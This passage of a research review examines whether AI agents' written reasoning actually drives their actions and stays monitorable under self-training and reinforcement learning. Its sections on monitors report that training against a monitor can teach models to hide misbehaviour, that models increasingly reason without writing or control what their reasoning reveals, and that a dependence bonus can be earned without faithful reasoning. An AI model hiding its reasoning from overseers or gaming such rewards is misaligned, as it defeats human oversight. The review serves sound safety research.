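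This seems to happen because any disturbance pushes Qwen3-8B towards how it behaves with thinking switched off. In that mode it speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, compared with 23.2% when it thinks. Truncation therefore both removes content and disrupts the format. To isolate the effect of content, Mendi and Bent compared truncated reasoning with filler. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, an effect they describe as modest but statistically reliable.

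### Rewarding an agent for depending on its reasoning

Mendi and Bent also trained Qwen3-8B on its own reasoning, which makes their experiment unusually relevant to self-training. In one version, they filtered by outcome, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct decisions, and dropped the thought term from the loss, so that it covered only the decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve, probably because the filter had kept only cases the model could already solve.

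In another version, they used reinforcement learning and tried to reward dependence directly. The reward was

r = C × (1 + 0.3 D)

where C is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would change the decision. A correct decision thus earned 1.3 if it seemed to depend on the full reasoning and 1 if it didn't.

The bonus didn't increase dependence on the content of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent point out that D has the same flaw as the truncation test, because a model can earn the bonus by being easily disrupted when its reasoning is cut short, whatever the reasoning says. A reward that compared real reasoning with filler would be harder to earn this way, but they have not tried one. They also found more variation between repeated runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards, so a single training run could easily have suggested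 an effect that wasn't there.

### Putting mistakes into the reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the agent produced by their critical training on 400 pairs of household actions. For each pair, they inserted a thought containing a plausible argument for the wrong action.

| Response to a misleading thought | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expert's action | 2.25% | 50.75% |
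| Chose the action the thought favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The remaining responses presumably contained no valid choice. Without misleading thoughts, the trained agent chose correctly 86.50% of the time after its own reasoning and 80.75% when it had to choose directly. It therefore got about 23 more pairs right with its own thoughts, though the unfamiliar format could account for some of that difference.

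As with the swapped thoughts, this resistance could mean that the agent has learned to reject bad arguments, or that it is now less influenced by thoughts of any kind.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying whether the agent can detect the mistake. An agent can easily reject "Desk 1 has no lamp" if its latest observation lists a lamp on desk 1, but even a careful agent has no grounds to reject the sentence once that observation has left the context. An agent that resists the mistake equally in both cases is probably ignoring its thoughts.

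Other trained agents follow inserted mistakes more readily. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model fine-tuned to reason before choosing an action. They replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera images unchanged. Its navigation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This is strong evidence that the reasoning can affect the action. It is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary driving, where the reasoning and the images usually agree and either might be enough to determine the action.

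Lin and colleagues then trained a version that chooses an action before explaining it, and it performed better in both driving and robot tasks. But because the explanation comes after the choice, a person can't change the action by correcting the explanation.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a robot-control model. Changing the object names in the model's reasoning, while leaving the instruction intact, lowered its success rate from 97.3% to 76.5%. The model evidently used its reasoning, but it still completed most tasks when the reasoning named the wrong object. In two failed runs that the researchers inspected, the robot went for the object named in the altered reasoning.

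### Edited reasoning in agents that use tools

Agents that look things up have a further source of information in what their tools return. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, proposes a test that holds this evidence fixed. The workshop paper compares answers given after the original reasoning, after edited reasoning and with no reasoning. The outcome is whether the evidence supports the answer, which the paper calls groundedness. With e for the evidence, the effect of an edit can be written as

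P(grounded | original reasoning, e) − P(grounded | edited reasoning, e)

Suppose an agent retrieves a page saying that a bridge opened in 1932, and the researchers change "1932" to "1923" in its reasoning. If the agent answers 1923, it has followed its reasoning against the evidence, and groundedness falls. If it answers 1932, it has probably taken the date from the page.

This kind of edit would have no effect on an agent that always checked its sources. Checking would be good for accuracy, but the test couldn't distinguish that agent from one whose written reasoning didn't affect its actions. Edits that remove a necessary inference would be more informative, because the agent couldn't simply find the answer in its sources.

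The results of these tests also depend on how they measure a change in the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) changes individual steps in an agent's reasoning and scores the effect as 1 − S, where S is the similarity in meaning between the original and new answers. A score of 0 means the edit made no difference. Depending on how S is computed, "1932" and "1923" could count as very similar, which would give a score near 0 even though the answer changed completely. Actions are easier to compare, since two commands are either the same or different.

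### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Editing the text can't reveal a cause that is missing from it, so researchers have to change the suspected cause and check whether it appears in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues did this for question answering in 2023 and found that irrelevant features of a prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In the household task, an experimenter could move "go to desk 1" from the top of the command list to the bottom. If the agent then went elsewhere and its thoughts never mentioned the list, they would have left out a cause of its choice, even if they matched its actions.

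Another approach is to check a model's internal activations for a decision made before the reasoning. Mendi and Bent trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to predict whether Qwen3-8B would speak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, it scored 0.976. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe already scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

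This is some evidence that the reasoning model's decision wasn't fixed in advance, though a simple probe can miss a decision that the model represents in a complicated way. The high score afterwards is less informative, because the probe may be picking up the conclusion from the text the model has just written.

Mendi and Bent also checked the reasons the model gave for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The stated reason matched the dataset's label 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 42.5% after training for correct decisions, and 47.4% with the bonus for dependence. The model became better at naming a good reason to speak, but this doesn't establish that it spoke for that reason. The probes found little sign of that reason before the reasoning began.

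### Prompted models and trained agents

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that researchers prompted but did not train on the task.

| Study | Agent tested | Training on its own thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Poker players | None for this task |
| Okcu and colleagues | Grid-game player | None for this task |
| Schmied and colleagues | Gemma2 27B in the UCB test | None, though smaller versions had it |
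| Dong and colleagues | Phone agents | Part of the data, at least for UI-TARS |
| Lin and colleagues | Driving model | Fine-tuned on supplied reasoning |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Household agent | Yes, when choosing between two actions |
| Mendi and Bent | Conversation assistant | Yes, when deciding whether to speak |

DeepSeek-Reasoner was trained as a reasoning model before it played poker, so it may have learned from a lot of its own reasoning on other tasks. But its behaviour can't show what happens when a developer repeatedly trains an agent on its own successful runs in one environment.

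The two closest experiments involve single choices, with no later steps for a thought to influence. In both, the agent's reasoning had a real but fairly small effect on its choice. An agent that carries a plan through fifty steps might depend on its thoughts much more, or it might learn the routine so well that it hardly needs them. Running Mendi and Bent's filler test on the same long tasks after each round of self-training would be a good way to find out.

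## Whether thoughts stay readable after repeated training

Developers who train an agent on its own runs usually do so more than once. The thoughts from each round become training text for the next, so small changes can build up. Over many rounds, thoughts might shrink to almost nothing, settle into stock phrases, describe things that aren't there, or become impossible for people to follow.

### The forces on the text

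Supervised fine-tuning tends to preserve style. The thought term of the loss, −log p(h | c), is lowest on average when the model writes each kind of thought as often as it appears in the training data, so a model that imitates readable thoughts will keep writing them. If another model first rewrites the thoughts into tidy prose, the data stays readable even as the agent's own wording gets worse, and the developer may not notice the change.

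The outcome filter decides which thoughts the model imitates, and it takes no account of readability. Let p₀(h | c) be the original chance of writing thought h, and s(h) the success rate of runs that contain it. If each new model reproduces its training data exactly and the success rates stay fixed, then after n rounds

pₙ(h | c) ∝ p₀(h | c) × s(h)ⁿ

Because of the exponent, any difference in success rates compounds, even one that has nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning.

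RL that rewards only outcomes also does not directly reward the model for keeping its thoughts clear, complete or even present. But many RL set-ups penalize drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), and this indirectly protects the original style.

### One thought over three rounds

The following illustration uses invented numbers. At step 3 of the household run, the agent might write one of three thoughts:

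- Full: "I have the paper. Next I need a desk lamp, which is probably on a desk."
- Short: "I have the paper, so now the lamp."
- Template: "Next step."

Suppose the agent knows these houses so well that it goes to desk 1 after a thought in any of the three styles. Suppose also that it keeps to one style throughout a run, and that the program stops runs that exceed a token limit. Runs in the full style then succeed 40% of the time, those in the short style 60%, and those in the template style 80%.

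| | Full | Short | Template | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 70% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| After round 1 | 58% | 25% | 17% | 52% |
| After round 2 | 45% | 29% | 26% | 56% |
| After round 3 | 32% | 31% | 37% | 61% |

After three rounds, the most common thought mentions neither the paper nor the lamp. A developer who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement.

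The token limit causes this change. Without it, the filter would leave the three shares roughly unchanged. A wording can also disappear by chance, because one that is missing from a single round's successful runs may not come back. Restarting from the original pretrained model each round, as STaR does, only partly protects against this, since the newest agent still generates the training data.

### Thought Cloning

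In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) made an early case for training agents on thoughts so that people could inspect the agents. Their agent worked in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It saw only the 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it, and its mission might be to find one object and put it next to another.

The training data consisted of a million trajectories from a hand-coded solver. Fixed rules, rather than a person or language model, translated the solver's internal plan into written thoughts such as "open red door to explore". Each thought matched the plan that had produced the action, except where Hu and Clune added random thoughts and actions as noise.

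The agent had two networks, both trained from scratch. One wrote a thought, and the other chose an action based on that thought, the mission and the observations. As in the first section, the loss had a thought term and an action term, but here the thought term had twice the weight of the action term. One comparison agent learned only the actions. Another had almost the same architecture as the main agent but no loss on its thoughts, to test whether the extra parameters explained any advantage.

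The agent trained on thoughts learned faster and finished ahead of the other two. Hu and Clune trained each kind of agent five times. The p-value at the end of training was 0.008, the lowest a two-sided rank test can give for five runs against five, so every run with thoughts presumably beat every run without them. The advantage grew on missions that were longer or more complex than those in the training data. When the solver supplied the thoughts at test time, the agent almost always succeeded, even on the hardest missions, which is good evidence that its actions depended on its thoughts.

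Hu and Clune then tested whether the thoughts would help a supervisor. Before actions such as picking up an object or opening a door, the agent nearly always wrote what it was about to do, even on unfamiliar missions. They halted the agent whenever its thoughts contained a forbidden plan. In separate tests, they forbade touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the object that the mission required. Halting prevented almost all the forbidden behaviour without changing the agent's weights. However, the measure counts only forbidden behaviour, so a rule that also stopped many harmless runs would score just as well.

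These conditions were close to ideal because the thoughts used a small set of phrases that a program could easily search for, the loss covered every thought, and training included no reward for success that could have moved the wording away from the solver's.

Even so, the text was fragile. An early version of the agent trained only with the solver's perfect thoughts, and at test time it alternated between wrong plans, which Hu and Clune could diagnose by reading its thoughts. But when they switched abruptly to training with the agent's own thoughts, it wrote too much nonsense. Switching gradually worked well.

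Later research has weakened the assumption that a supervisor can learn what matters by reading an agent's thoughts. Faithfulness tests have found trained agents whose actions don't follow from their thoughts. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families could fail to reveal important information even when the models needed that reasoning to reach their answers. Hu and Clune had warned that agents might learn persuasive but false rationalizations from people.

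### Shrinking thoughts in RAGEN

Thought Cloning used imitation only. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with RL on their own runs, so the agents learned only from thoughts they had written themselves, before acting. Its experiments on simple games used a small Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Rewards depended on the outcome, with a penalty of 0.1 for a response that lacked the required format of a thought followed by an action.

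In the Bandit game, the agent chooses once between two options whose names hint at their payoffs. In Reversed Bandit, the names are misleading. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets over several turns. The table gives the average number of tokens at three points in training.

| Game | Agent | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Writes thoughts | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
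| Bandit | Acts directly | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Reversed Bandit | Writes thoughts | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Reversed Bandit | Acts directly | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | Writes thoughts | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Sokoban | Acts directly | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

The agents that acted directly still produced tokens, so these counts seem to include the action. Subtracting those agents' token counts suggests that the thoughts shrank from about 53 tokens to 5 in Bandit, and from about 239 to 30 in Sokoban. The format penalty couldn't prevent this, because a five-token thought in the right place satisfies it.

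Thoughts shrank less in Reversed Bandit, from about 56 tokens to 18. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lasts longer when the task is harder, which fits the idea that training keeps the thoughts that raise the success rate. They attribute the shrinkage to the sparse, delayed rewards of tasks with many turns. Delayed rewards over many turns can't be the whole explanation, because Bandit has only one turn and its responses shrank by 73%, compared with 71% in Sokoban.

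Thoughts helped more in Bandit than in Sokoban. Agents trained on Bandit with thoughts scored 100% on new option names and 68% on the reversed game, compared with 81% and 56% without them. In Sokoban, agents with and without thoughts did about equally well, so the Sokoban agent probably lost little by writing less. On a version with unfamiliar symbols, the agent without thoughts solved 67 of 256 puzzles and the one with thoughts solved 48.

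The content of the thoughts changed as well as their length. Early in training, the Bandit agent reasoned in varied ways about what the names implied, but later it repeated fixed phrases. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. Some agents also earned high rewards while describing situations that didn't match the game.

One warning sign was a narrowing spread of rewards among repeated attempts at the same task. In a run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Dropping the quarter of tasks whose rewards varied least extended stable training on FrozenLake from 100 steps to 140, and dropping half prevented the collapse.

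### Varied thoughts that ignore the situation

A stock phrase is easy to spot when an agent keeps repeating it. In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious failure they call template collapse, in which the thoughts remain fluent and varied but no longer depend on the situation.

Developers often track the variety of an agent's text by its entropy, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. Let X be the context before a thought and Z the thought. The total variety splits into two parts:

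H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much a thought reveals about the context it came from, and conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much thoughts vary within one context.

Suppose an agent faces four equally common situations and has two equally likely phrasings for each, so it uses eight different thoughts in all. After template collapse, it picks one of eight stock thoughts at random, regardless of the situation.

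| | Total variety | Information about the situation | Variety within a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| After collapse | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

A developer who tracked only the variety within each situation would think the agent's reasoning had become richer.

Wang, Gui and colleagues detect the change by calculating the probability the model assigns to each thought under every prompt in a batch, then counting how often the prompt that produced the thought gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed agent would score 1.6%, the chance level. In their training runs, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this score fell before task success did. A related measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success across runs, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. The 0.39 correlation is only moderate,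 so the measure is more useful for warning of trouble than for predicting success.

They trace the collapse to tasks on which all the agent's attempts earn the same reward. The RL update compares each attempt with the average for its task:

A = R − average R

If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, the advantage A is 0 for each, so the reward contributes nothing to the weight update. The KL penalty and a bonus for varied text still change the weights, in much the same way for every task. Over time, these updates can erase the differences between the thoughts the agent writes for different tasks.

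Their remedy is to update only on the tasks with the most varied rewards, much like RAGEN's filter. With one common RL algorithm, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, but hardly changed its scores on two arithmetic tasks. With another algorithm, the FrozenLake score fell by 3 points. Filtering also stopped helping when the ice was so slippery that differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

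A further experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. The researchers sorted tasks into quarters by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The less the rewards varied, the less often the agent succeeded and the less its thoughts depended on the situation.

Self-training with an outcome filter usually lacks the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, but it keeps every success on easy tasks, where thoughts may matter least. WebClipper leaves out the easiest questions, which might also help preserve useful thoughts, but it doesn't test this.

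Response length is a poor test for template collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues present shrinking responses as a sign of collapse, but in their Sokoban examples, responses got shorter both with and without the filter. An agent can shorten its thoughts because it has collapsed or because it has stopped writing things it didn't need.

### Text that people can't follow

A thought can depend closely on the situation and still be unreadable. The invented shorthand from the household example, "pap2 ok; dl>dk1", would score very well on the test in *RAGEN-2*. Jose reported in 2025 that some reasoning models trained with RL wrote passages that readers couldn't follow, then returned to ordinary prose for the answer. Those models were answering questions rather than carrying out long tasks as agents.

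The closest evidence on models trained repeatedly on their own filtered reasoning still comes from STaR, where sampling more randomly gradually made the written arithmetic meaningless. In agents, there is much stronger evidence that thoughts get shorter or turn into templates than that they become illegible.

### Rewards for clearer or more informative thoughts

Developers can reward the written thoughts directly, as MiniMax does. Its rules on structure and language can keep the prose tidy, but they don't check whether it contains the reasons for an action, and the format penalty in *RAGEN* checks even less.

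A stricter approach uses a second model to read the thoughts and penalise problems it finds in them. However, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training against such a monitor can encourage models to hide misbehaviour.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It favours thoughts that have high mutual information with the model's subsequent output. *RAGEN-2* also uses mutual information, but to measure the link between the situation and the thought.

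*Monitorability Is Trainable* tested its method on three models with deliberately damaged reasoning. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The reasoning became more useful to monitors in all three. The paper also reports that the method helped monitors predict the safety of responses from undamaged models.

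A high reward is only limited evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. A thought that announces the next action is highly informative about that action, as the labelled decisions in the poker game were, but it needn't reveal why the model chose it. Text in a private code could be informative too, so developers who want thoughts that people can read may need a separate check for legibility. The model can also satisfy any such check in unintended ways.

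### How far developers could rely on visible reasoning in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written thoughts are part of that evidence, and their value depends partly on whether the model needs to write them.

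Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model must write out its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks because the text serves as working memory. If so, an agent could stop writing its thoughts on routine steps but would still have to write them on difficult ones. The argument still holds for tasks that a model can't do without writing, but models can now do harder tasks without writing than they once could.

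In tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems differ from agents' tasks. But a person rarely needs 40 minutes of thought to choose the next click or command, so a model this capable may need written reasoning for few of its individual actions. It would still need notes for facts that have left its context.

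OpenAI's view of whether reasoning stays monitorable has changed within a year. In December 2025, its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that RL had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale it studied. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over what their reasoning showed, and that further post-training reduced this control. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in the forum post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*).

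The most detailed explanation comes from Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they studied two abilities that tend to make models harder to monitor. The first is the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which improved with some architecture changes and as pretraining made the model better at predicting text. The second is the ability to control what the written reasoning shows, which RL and training on model-generated data can increase. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction is linked to reasoning without writing.

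Self-generated trajectories are model-generated data, so the second result is directly relevant to self-training. It also conflicts with OpenAI's March finding that more post-training reduced such control. The models and their training had presumably changed in the eight months between the two findings, so developers can't assume either result will hold for their next model. Wang, Low and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they suggest reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as models become more capable.

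AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

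These frontier models went through many kinds of training, so the tests can't isolate the effect of repeated rounds on an agent's own trajectories. The results still change what a developer should expect from such rounds. The small RAGEN agents dropped their thoughts in games where thinking helped little. As models learn to do more without writing, written thoughts will help little on more tasks, and training on outcomes alone will do less to keep them informative.
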